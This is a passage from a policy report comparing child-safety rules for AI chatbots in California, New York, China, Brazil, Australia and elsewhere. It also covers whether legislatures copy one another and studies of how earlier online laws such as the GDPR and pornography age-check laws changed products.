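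The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 chatbot behaviours. These include simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, flattering excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks and suggesting that the child needs to return often. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children. Larger companies must pay for independent audits, the first by 2029, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

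SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on chatbot behaviour do not begin until 1 July. As written, it appears to end SB 243's requirement for break reminders for minors six months before anything replaces it. Few companies are likely to stop the reminders in January, because doing so would probably save very little and would look bad.

New York's law covers more chatbots than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts research and technical assistants only if they can't talk about anything else, so ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would not be exempt. The law expressly excludes conversations with users who are physically outside New York.

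The 12 barred kinds of feature fall roughly into five groups:

- **Pretending to be a person.** The chatbot must not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel, or deceive minors about being a machine.
- **Forming a relationship.** It must not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or act as an authority figure. It must not present opinions as its own, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
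- **Using personal memories.** It must not use information about the user's health, well-being or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.
- **Encouraging harm or secrecy.** It must not promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, produce sexually explicit material, or encourage the user to hide conversations or avoid seeking help.
- **Putting engagement first.** It must not let efforts to keep people talking override its safety measures.

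The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be a minor, but it avoids the loophole this creates in SB 243. The company may offer the barred features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. If it checks nobody's age, it has to remove the features for everyone in New York.

New York also has no general "reasonable measures" standard for its list. California requires a company to make a reasonable effort to prevent a bad reply, whereas New York makes it unlawful to provide a feature that generates one. A court might distinguish a feature designed to produce such replies from one that does so by accident. If it didn't, a thousand accidental replies could cost a company up to $25 million, which is a strong reason to keep replies to New York's teenagers well within the limits.

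### China and Brazil

China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, as long as these don't offer such interaction, according to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules can therefore apply to a general-purpose chatbot when it comforts people but not when it solves equations.

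Companies must not provide minors with virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes officials who linked the measures to concerns including minors' mental well-being. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the measures cover. Companies must also provide a special mode for minors, in which parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

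Several rules protect adults too. A service may not pander to users so much that it causes emotional dependence and damages their real relationships, and it may not aim to replace human contact. The chatbot must remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly without trying to prolong it. If a user's life appears to be in danger, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

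According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to apply to companies based outside China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. The measures are therefore unlikely to change ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly, though they matter for Chinese companies that also sell companion apps abroad.

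Brazil's Law 15.211 covers digital products aimed at minors or likely to attract them, wherever the company is based. Companies must design their products to reduce risks such as sexual exploitation and self-harm, avoid encouraging compulsive use, and give parents tools for supervision. They need a reliable age check before showing material unsuitable for minors, and self-declaration is not enough. They may use data from the check only to establish age. The law does not list forbidden chatbot replies, and its duties for chatbots leave much more to the regulator's interpretation than the Californian and New York lists do.

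### A 15-year-old asks a chatbot to stay

Suppose a 15-year-old girl who hasn't mentioned self-harm tells a chatbot that it is her only friend and asks it to stay with her. A warm reply could be, "Of course I'll stay. You're my best friend too, and I'd miss you." A careful reply could be, "I'm an AI, so I can't be a friend the way a person can. Is there someone in your family or at school you could tell about this? I can help you work out what to say."

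In Britain, the warm reply is probably lawful because it is not pornographic and does not encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If the Online Safety Act covers the chatbot, the company has to assess and reduce risks from harmful content, but an affectionate sentence is not an obvious example of such content.

Australia's codes don't forbid the warm reply either, but the new Act probably does, at least if the chatbot regularly answers children like this. "You're my best friend too" simulates intimacy, and saying it to a child with no other friends could encourage her to depend on the chatbot instead of people. The duty applies to the service as a whole, so a single sentence might not be a breach, but the company would need to show it had taken practicable steps to prevent such conversations.

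EU law has no rule specifically about this kind of reply. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, OpenAI must consider whether conversations like this endanger minors and take measures if they do. The AI Act's ban would apply only if the system exploited the girl's age, distorted her behaviour and made significant harm likely. One affectionate reply would hardly meet that test, but a product that repeatedly persuaded lonely children to withdraw from their families might.

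California's SB 243 lets the company's chatbot call itself her friend, provided that it reminds her that it is an AI and suggests a break every three hours. From July 2027, California will require the company to take reasonable measures to prevent most of the warm reply, because "I'd miss you" claims an emotion and the rest probably encourages her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The session must also end after an hour unless a parent has changed the limit, and by default the chatbot won't remember the conversation the next day.

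New York bars the warm reply because it implies both a personal relationship and human feelings. The careful reply seems safe because it answers what she said and sends her towards other people. But a good follow-up question could be risky. If the chatbot asked whether she had been feeling hopeless, a lawyer might argue that this went beyond a direct response to her message. The attorney general can and should clarify this through regulations, because a counsellor would probably want to ask that question.

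China's rules clearly bar a companion service from acting as a 15-year-old girl's boyfriend or sister. They may also bar it from acting as her best friend, because they cover other intimate relationships as well as relatives and partners. Even if friendship is allowed, the company must not induce emotional dependence. At her age she doesn't need parental consent, but the service must switch her to its mode for minors once it identifies her as a minor.

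Brazilian law requires the company to design the product to avoid compulsive use, but it doesn't dictate the wording of the reply. The company would struggle to defend a chatbot that had learned to beg the girl not to leave. The careful reply appears lawful in all of these places, but it may not be best for the girl, because a lonely child may experience it as a rejection.

### Requirements that a single product can satisfy

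Two requirements are nested if meeting the stricter one also meets the looser one. For example, SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours for known minors, and China requires one every two hours, so a chatbot that reminds children every two hours satisfies both. Two requirements conflict if no single product can comply with both.

Most of the rules on conversation are nested or can at least be combined. A company could put all identified under-18s in one mode that:

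- never simulates a romance, friendship or family relationship;
- says plainly that it is an AI and never claims to have feelings;
- produces no sexual, very violent or self-harm material;
- encourages children to talk to trusted people and take breaks;
- forgets personal matters at the end of each session;
- stops after an hour, and after two hours in a day;
- refers a child in danger to a local helpline.

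The combined product would be stricter than any one place requires. New York, for example, has no daily time limit, and California doesn't ban professional roles or personal opinions. The product would still need a few local details, such as the right helpline number, but a company can store these in a list by country.

Companies may not want to offer a single product everywhere, even if it is possible. New York's ban on professional relationships could stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is her maths tutor. Its ban on opinions could stop the chatbot from calling one of her essays better than another, depending on how broadly the attorney general reads it. If a company thinks that teenagers elsewhere value these features, it will apply the bans only in New York. It would lose much less by extending to every market the rules against telling a child to hide her conversations.

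California and New York also allow a company to avoid age checks by treating everyone as a child. In Britain, Australia and Brazil, removing adult material for everyone would eliminate the main reason for a check. But California's option would limit adults to two hours a day and switch off the memory that many of them use for work. A large general-purpose chatbot would lose far more by doing this than by checking ages, though a small educational app might lose almost nothing.

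### Requirements that conflict

The clearest conflicts concern personal data. China requires users of the covered services to register and to provide their age and a guardian or emergency contact. According to Latham & Watkins, companies must also continue to follow an earlier Chinese regulation on verifying users' real identities. New York, by contrast, requires companies to offer at least one age check that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. A company therefore cannot satisfy both sets of rules with a single global registration process.

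Laws outside China mostly allow a common age-check system, though building one takes some care. New York requires companies to delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data just to find out whether a user is a minor. Australia's codes require the effect on privacy to be proportionate. A company could meet all of these rules by having an outside service check a user's age and return only "adult" or "child". The company would then keep the answer and delete the photograph or document.

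Audits make this slightly harder because California requires companies to keep the documents that auditors need for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. New York's deletion rule has exceptions for New York and federal law but not for California law. A company can probably comply with both states' rules by keeping records of how well its age checks work, but not individuals' documents such as identity cards.

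Laws conflict more directly over records of conversations about self-harm. If a company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot, California requires it to keep the relevant records and the child's account for at least three years. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, with particular attention to data collected from children. That right has an exception for legal duties, but only those under EU or member-state law. A company that applied California's rule to a teenager in Germany might have to refuse a deletion request that German law requires it to grant. China also requires companies to let users delete their chat histories.

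California's and New York's rules on chatbot memory conflict in purpose, even where a company can obey both. California requires companies to switch off memory but exempts information needed for a child's safety, while New York's law has no such exception. A boy might tell a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, then ask it on Wednesday how many painkillers are dangerous. The chatbot would be more likely to recognise the danger if it remembered Monday's conversation, but in New York it apparently can't use what he said. A company could comply with both laws by switching off all memory everywhere, but this would make the chatbot less safe for children in California.

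The laws also differ on when a company must alert a child's parents. In China, a company must promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. California lets the company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead, and makes an exception to notifying a linked parent if that could put the child at risk of serious harm. A strict worldwide rule of always contacting parents could endanger some of the children it was meant to protect, such as those with a violent parent.

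## Whether legislatures are copying one another

The more alike child-safety laws become, the harder it is to tell what companies would have done by choice. The reason the laws are converging also affects whether they will continue to. Legislatures that copy one another will probably keep doing so, while those that responded separately to the same scandal may diverge once attention to it fades.

### How to recognise copying

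Similar aims are weak evidence of copying, because legislators in many places read about the same teenagers' suicides. They may also have read the 2024 bestseller in which the New York University professor Jonathan Haidt proposed an under-16 social media ban (Perrino, 2026, *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*), so two parliaments that ban under-16s may both be following Haidt rather than each other.

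Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than shared broad requirements. Any legislature worried about suicide might require a crisis protocol, but there is no obvious reason to remind users every three hours, rather than every two or four, that they are talking to a machine. California chose three hours for known minors, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports the same interval in New York and Washington. China chose two hours for its time reminders. The three American states probably didn't arrive at the same number independently.

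Politicians sometimes say openly that they are following another country. News Wire's *Labour pledges under-16 social media ban to select committee in 100 days* (2026) quotes New Zealand's Labour Party promising in October to "join Australia" in introducing a digital duty of care. Labour was copying a bill that Australia's parliament didn't pass until late November.

Advocacy groups also publish model bills for legislators to adapt. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), drafted for three American consumer, privacy and child-safety groups, reuses wording from existing laws and bills where possible and has brackets where each jurisdiction adds its own details. The coalition behind state "Kids Code" laws has also added chatbot protections to its model bill, according to Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills*. Two states can therefore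 end up with identical sentences even if neither looked at the other's law.

### Australia's under-16 law and its imitators

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms, including TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), according to Reuters' *Factbox-From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026).

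The Australian government already considers its own law too weak. In mid-2026 it proposed letting eSafety demand documents as well as information from platforms. The opposition Liberals and the Greens sent the proposal to an eight-week Senate inquiry (McGuirk, 2026, *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*).

By October 2026 more than 60 countries were formally exploring age restrictions, but Perrino found that only seven had implemented a ban. He names 11 that have passed or implemented some national restriction: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) cites a lower count from the news agency AFP, of just over 20 countries taking steps to restrict access. The two counts presumably use different definitions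 of a step.

The table shows some of the main laws and proposals.

| Place | Age limit | Rule | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Under 16 | No accounts on major platforms | In force since December 2025 |
| Britain | Under 16 | Ban | Announced in June |
| Malaysia | Under 16 | Ban, with government identity checks | Postponed from June to January 2027 |
| Karnataka, India | Under 16 | Ban | Announced in March |
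| New Zealand | Under 16 | Ban | Bill introduced in August, then stalled |
| Canada | Under 16 | Regulator could ban accounts unless companies show they can remove harmful content | Bill introduced in June |
| Brazil | Under 16 | Platforms link the child's account to a parent's | In force since March |
| United Arab Emirates | Under 15 | Ban | Announced in August, to start about a year later |
| Greece | Under 15 | Ban | Planned for January 2027 |
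| Denmark, Slovenia, Sweden | Under 15 | Ban | Proposed or in preparation |
| Austria | Under 14 | Ban | In preparation |
| European Union | Under 13, with supervised access until 15 | Ban, then limits | Proposed in September |

New Zealand is the clearest case of copying. A governing-party MP, Catherine Wedd, modelled a bill on Australia's law in 2025, and the government introduced its own version in August 2026. The Straits Times' *New Zealand opposition backs social media ban for under-16s* (2026) describes a duty on platforms to take reasonable steps to verify ages. The government proposed a maximum penalty of 10% of a company's global revenue instead of a fixed sum like Australia's. The bill stalled because the prime minister's coalition partners opposed it, although the two largest parties support a ban.

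Elsewhere the evidence of copying is weaker. China began restricting minors' access in 2019, years before Australia. Brazil lets under-16s keep their accounts under a parent's supervision. Most of the European governments in the table chose a minimum age of 15 rather than Australia's 16, which suggests that they took at most the general idea from Australia and wrote their own rules. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. Early reports that Australian teenagers widely evade the ban may deter other governments.

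Companies can also slow the spread. According to Perrino, Malaysia postponed its ban after companies declined to comply, reportedly because they thought processing so many identity documents was unsafe.

Among the Australian laws that other countries might copy, the duty of care may matter more for chatbots than the account laws, which mainly concern social media. New Zealand's Labour Party would put AI chatbots under its duty of care and leave them out of the account ban. Perrino also finds that governments worldwide prefer requirements for safer design to full bans. If he is right, more countries are likely to require chatbot companies to change their products than to exclude children from them.

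### American chatbot laws after SB 243

As late as February 2026, only California and New York had laws specifically about companion chatbots, according to AVPA (2026), a trade association for age-check companies. New York's S-3008C, an earlier law than the one described above, took effect in November 2025, two months before California's SB 243.

MultiState reported that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had also enacted laws by spring 2026. Connecticut followed in June with a law that took effect on 1 October, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. That makes at least seven states. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, also lists self-harm protocols in Georgia, Iowa and New Hampshire. If all three are enacted laws, the total is ten. This count excludes states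 such as Nevada and Utah, whose laws cover only mental-health chatbots.

Far more bills are in circulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Three clauses recur in the laws and bills:

- The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. Almost every bill includes some version of this.
- The company must have a protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm, usually including a referral to a crisis service. Connecticut also requires reasonable efforts to detect such conversations.
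- The chatbot must not produce sexual content for minors. Many bills also bar it from simulating a romance with a child.

A company can meet all three with one product. The states differ more on enforcement and on whom the rules cover. A Hawaii bill applied its rules for children when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, while Arizona's covered only minors who held accounts. A 14-year-old using a chatbot without an account might therefore be protected under Hawaii's wording but not under Arizona's.

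Most bills leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) identifies measures from California, New York and Washington that let individuals sue. A Tennessee proposal would make some chatbot behaviour a serious felony.

The best evidence of copying comes from Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, which found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska were structured like Oregon's SB 1546 but had similarly worded limits on companies' liability. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could benefit companies like Meta and Google. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing.

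Legislators in Arizona and Nebraska had introduced their bills by February, before Oregon's legislature passed SB 1546 in March, so one cannot conclude that the six states copied an Oregon law. Legislators may have used Oregon's bill before it passed, or a draft that they all received from someone else. An executive at Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) also reports that technology companies want rules that exempt some of their key products.

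Bradford described lobbying that spreads strict rules, but here companies seem to have lobbied for weaker ones before most states had any, and legislatures can copy exemptions as easily as duties.

Copying explains only some of this legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found that the 2026 bills shared a concern, often prompted by the same self-harm cases, but differed greatly, even in how they defined "chatbot". One would expect this if most legislators were responding separately to the same events while a smaller group worked from common drafts.

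### Did the ban on emotional dependence spread?

China, New York and Australia all adopted rules in 2026 against chatbots that make people emotionally dependent. Some borrowing could have occurred, because China's measures had taken effect in July and New York's text was already public when the Australian MP Kate Chaney's amendment passed the lower house in October.

The wording of the laws suggests that they have separate origins. China's names forbidden relationships, New York's lists features, and Australia's clause applies only where a product both simulates closeness and encourages dependence. If one legislature had copied another, the texts would probably have more in common.

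Many other politicians had the same worry at about the same time. The British government had raised it, and Senator John Curtis cited "unhealthy emotional dependence" when he introduced a federal bill in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The problem was also easy to see in any country where children used companion apps. The idea probably arose separately in China. American proposals may have encouraged Australia somewhat, but a speech or drafting note that cited them would be much better evidence than the dates.

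California and New York both wrote sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, into their 2026 chatbot bills. The word is unusual in a statute, so one state may have copied the other. But AI researchers had used it for years, so the two legislatures could also have taken it from the same experts.

### The contest in Congress

Congress has several competing bills, and they disagree on whether children should use companion chatbots at all.

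| Bill | Main sponsors | Approach | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Verify ages and bar under-18s from AI companions | Passed a Senate committee unanimously, April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz, Schatz | Family accounts for under-13s, parental controls, no targeted advertising | Introduced, April 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Husted, Kim | Self-reported age, parental contact details, protective settings for minors | Introduced, July 2026 |
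| KIDS Act | A House package | Duty to reduce harm from design features, self-harm protocols | Passed the House, June 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey | No advertising in chatbots | Passed a Senate committee, August 2026 |

The GUARD Act, from October 2025, would ban AI companions for children even with a parent's permission. The CHATBOT Act would leave the decision mostly to parents, who could set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. ITIF prefers the second approach because a ban would force every adult to prove their age and would cut teenagers off from support at night. But parental controls do little for children whose parents are absent or abusive, and those children may be among the most likely to depend on a chatbot.

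Senator Jon Husted's revision of his CHAT Act shows that the debate is changing. The original bill would have required a parent to register a child's account, and ITIF criticised it for applying rules meant for companion chatbots to ChatGPT and even Siri. The July version replaced the parental registration rule and put chatbots into tiers. It would also prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

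None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. In November the Future of Privacy Forum still described an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", which suggests that Congress had not replaced the state laws.

Any federal law would raise the question of pre-emption, which is whether it overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard, which leaves stricter state laws in place, or a maximum, which overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a federal framework that would override many state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding lawful state child-safety rules. State chatbot laws for children are therefore politically safer than most other state AI laws, although the order doesn't bind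 Congress.

### One national rule or many state experiments

The argument for a single rule is partly about cost. A company has to follow several definitions of a chatbot and several tests for whether it knows a user's age, and it can't reliably tell which state a user is in. A large company can pay lawyers to track all this, but a small one may not be able to. A single rule would also protect children in states with no law, where a chatbot that discusses suicide badly is just as dangerous.

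The argument for letting states experiment is that nobody knows which rules work. ITIF itself says that too little research has been done on how AI companions affect children, and asks Congress to fund studies. If New York limits a chatbot's memory and Oregon doesn't, researchers could compare what happens to teenagers in the two states. A bad state rule would also harm fewer people than a bad federal one. States have also acted where Congress hasn't, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) points out.

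However, the experiment works only if companies give the two states different products. If they apply New York's limit everywhere, there is no comparison group, and New York's legislature has in effect made a national rule without the votes of anyone outside the state.

A federal floor looks like the best compromise. Congress could require the clauses that states already largely agree on, such as disclosure and a self-harm protocol, and let states experiment with memory, time limits and emotional dependence. Companies would then face different state requirements only on the disputed rules. A weak federal ceiling would be the worst outcome for children. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, warned Transformer that the state bills with industry carve-outs risked "cementing the status quo", and a federal ceiling could do the same nationwide.

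### What could halt the spread

American courts are probably the greatest threat to the state laws, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In March 2025 a federal judge struck down an Arkansas law that required parental consent for minors' social media accounts. Three months later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The two rulings suggest that states have more freedom to restrict children's access to sexual material than to lawful conversation.

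On that reasoning, the limits on sexual content are the part of the chatbot laws most likely to survive a court challenge. New York's restrictions on opinions and emotional appeals look more vulnerable, and ITIF expects lawsuits against time limits. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do at that early stage of a bereaved mother's case against Character.AI.

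Copying makes a state's law more vulnerable to court rulings in other states. If ten states use the same clause and a court strikes it down in one, companies can cite the decision against the other nine. Winters and colleagues drafted their model bill with constitutional challenges in mind, which may be one of the better reasons to copy it.

Foreign governments that regulate American technology companies face pressure from Washington. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory against these companies. The same month, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with European or British law might break American law. His warning could weaken the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, because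 it gives them a legal reason not to apply foreign rules in the United States.

So far the pressure hasn't visibly stopped new child-safety laws. The EU proposed its age limits in September 2026, and Australia passed its duty of care two months later. American officials are also in a weak position to call such rules unfair when Senate committees are advancing similar ones.

In Australia the threat is domestic, because the opposition has promised to repeal the duty of care (Cunningham, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law amid free speech concerns*). The promise doesn't cover the under-16 account law, which passed in 2024 with the opposition's support and so would probably survive a change of government. Repealing the duty of care would remove the example that New Zealand's Labour Party wants to follow, but by the 2028 election companies would have had time to build the safeguards, and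 other countries might have passed their own versions.

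## Statistical studies of earlier online laws

Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of whether a law changed chatbots outside the jurisdiction that passed it. In the closest studies, which cover older products, researchers measured whether European privacy law changed websites elsewhere and how people reacted when American states required age checks for pornography.

### European privacy law outside Europe

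The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Bradford and others often cite it as an example of the Brussels effect.

An open web page usually contacts other companies' servers, for instance to load adverts or count visitors, and those companies can use the contact to track people. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018. They also counted how many of these domains set cookies, which are small files used to recognise the same browser later. They sorted the websites by the location of the owner and of the audience, because the GDPR doesn't apply when both are outside the EU.

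| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside domains | Immediate change in domains setting cookies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside EU | Outside EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect, but the effect was small and brief. The average website in that group contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% fall means roughly one fewer domain for every three websites. By November 2018, these websites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October, though it then fell again, perhaps because the Safari and Firefox browsers had started to block tracking cookies.

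The main weakness is that the GDPR could have affected almost any website, so Peukert and colleagues had no clearly unaffected comparison group and had to compare each group with its own earlier trend. They did rule out some other explanations. Piracy websites, which tend to ignore the law, showed no significant change. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal two months earlier.

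The groups are also approximate, because Peukert and colleagues inferred a website's audience from clues such as its language, domain ending and traffic rankings. The owner of an American website with a few European visitors may not have known whether the law applied. If such owners removed trackers in May to be safe and restored them once they were less worried, the data would look just like a brief Brussels effect.

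Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), studied what websites promised their users by collecting the privacy policies of 693 popular websites roughly weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. The American websites' policies grew by 17% on average between April and July 2018, but longer policies did not necessarily give all users more rights. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same policy but offered rights such as deleting one's data only to users in Europe.

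Human coders checked the policies of 150 American websites against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for American users. Google and Facebook had changed their policies worldwide, while Amazon had changed only its European ones.

Frankenreiter also tested whether some websites gave all users the same rights because of the cost of separate versions. If so, this should have been more common among websites with many European users and among small websites, which have less money for separate versions. Among the 70 American websites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European users made no clear difference, and large websites were more likely than small ones to give everyone the same rights. Dating and adult websites were also more likely to do so, presumably because their customers worry more about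 privacy.

The sample of seventy websites is small, but the result is still a problem for the economic theory. It suggests that reputation, or a wish to keep American regulators away, mattered more than the cost of running two systems.

Frankenreiter's method has a different weakness, because companies don't always do what their policies say. Facebook promised users everywhere that it would use facial recognition only if they turned it on. According to a later US government complaint, Facebook asked Europeans to opt in but turned the feature on automatically for many Americans.

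### How both findings can be true

The two studies measured different parts of a website. A company can limit the right to delete data to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy and checking where each request comes from, but removing a tracker from a page changes the page for every visitor unless the company maintains two versions. Frankenreiter makes this point and accepts that his method would miss changes such as the removal of a tracker.

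The studies also set different thresholds. A website that dropped one tracker would count towards Peukert and colleagues' average, but it could still fail all nine requirements that Frankenreiter's coders checked.

Another difference is that the fall in tracking came mostly from less popular websites, while Frankenreiter's American sample consisted of some of the most visited websites in the country. Neither study found much evidence that large American websites reduced their tracking of Americans because of the GDPR.

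One law can probably change chatbots worldwide in some respects and only locally in others. A change to a model's training resembles the removal of a tracker, whereas a right to delete conversations, or a parent's right to see them, is more like a clause in a privacy policy. Companies can also withdraw rights they have offered. In April 2018 Airbnb let any user ask it to erase their personal information, but by January 2019 it promised full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

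### Child-safety changes at four large companies

For *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) searched the announcements of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes meant to improve children's privacy or safety, and found 128 between 2017 and early 2024. Meta announced 61 of them, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11.

The changes clustered in 2021, when the companies announced 42. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code took full effect that September. The code requires high-privacy settings by default, and 25 of the year's changes were to defaults, compared with 12 in the previous four years combined. Most of the 25 came in the summer or early autumn. Wood concludes that the code probably first prompted the changes. He is probably right about many of them, because their dates and content match the code's timing and requirements.

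However, timing alone can't prove causation. Only five announcements mentioned a law, and none of the five cited the British code. Companies were also under other pressure. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing leaked Facebook research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. That coverage can't explain what Instagram did in July, but it may explain some later changes. Wood also counts changes that companies made before a law took effect, which is sensible because companies prepare in advance. But with several major laws in seven years, many dates would fall shortly before or after one of them by chance.

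The count gives equal weight to a new default for millions of teenagers and a new page of safety advice. A company that publicises every change will also appear more active than one that makes changes quietly. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed, but only eight replied.

Wood's tallies sort the changes by year, company, type and risk, but not by country, so they don't show how many were worldwide. He recommends that companies state where each change applies. Some announcements already include part of this information. In July 2021, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16, or under 18 in certain countries, so it had built one feature for many countries and varied the age limit.

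A follow-up study, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), covers 70 platforms, including AI chatbots. It records 108 changes between 2024 and 2026, and finds that some major platforms have moved from protective defaults towards tools that users have to switch on themselves. The total isn't comparable with Wood's 128, because the two studies cover different numbers of companies and years. The follow-up examines how British and EU rules affected services, so it can't show whether those rules changed chatbots in other places, such as Canada. Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* raises the more basic question of whether these changes make children safer, which nobody yet knows.

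### Where users went when American states required age checks

Louisiana's age-check law for pornography websites took effect in January 2023. Only some other states followed, so researchers could compare states with and without such a law. This kind of comparison is much harder to do with the GDPR.

A simple comparison would still mislead, because states differ in many ways. The synthetic control method instead compares the state that has the law with a weighted average of several states that don't, chosen to match it closely before the law. Suppose (with invented numbers) that searches for a website were at 80 in the state with the law, 70 in state A and 95 in state B. An average weighted 60% to A and 40% to B also gives 80. If that average tracked the first state closely for a year or more before the law, it is a reasonable guide to what would have happened there without it. If the average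 later rises to 85 while searches in the first state fall to 45, the researcher estimates that the law reduced searches by 47%.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, applied this method to Google searches. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reported these changes in states that passed a law:

- searches for the largest complying website fell by 46.6%;
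- searches for the largest non-complying website rose by 48.1%;
- searches for VPNs rose by 34.2%.

Another version put the first figure at 51%, three months after the laws passed. Lang and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices of method, so they are unlikely to have picked a flattering result. But searches don't directly measure visits or VPN use. People can type an address directly, and someone who has already installed a VPN has no reason to search for one. In a similar analysis by the Phoenix Center (2025), an American think tank, the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks. That could mean that people stopped using VPNs, or that most of those who wanted one had found it.

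*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, an American economics working paper, measures behaviour more directly by using individuals' browsing records. In many states, Pornhub and other prominent websites had responded to the laws by blocking everyone, including adults, but total time on adult websites fell by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top websites, about 50 were on websites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to other websites, and roughly 10 disappeared.

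About 60% of the viewing on the blocked websites therefore continued through VPNs. This also means that search figures can greatly exaggerate a law's effect, since searches for the main complying website had fallen by about half. None of these totals is specific to children, who might be less able than adults to pay for a VPN or more willing to try an unfamiliar website.

The websites' response also shows how easily a company can treat neighbouring states differently, even without knowing exactly where each visitor is. Pornhub blocked visitors who appeared to be in a state with a law and stayed open to everyone else, including many people who were actually in the blocked states.

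The synthetic control method detects this kind of splitting well but convergence poorly. If a company responds to California's law by changing its product in every state, California and its synthetic control will change together, and the researcher will find no effect. A study of chatbots that relied on this method alone could therefore conclude that a law had failed when it had changed the product across the whole country.

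### Australia's under-16 account law

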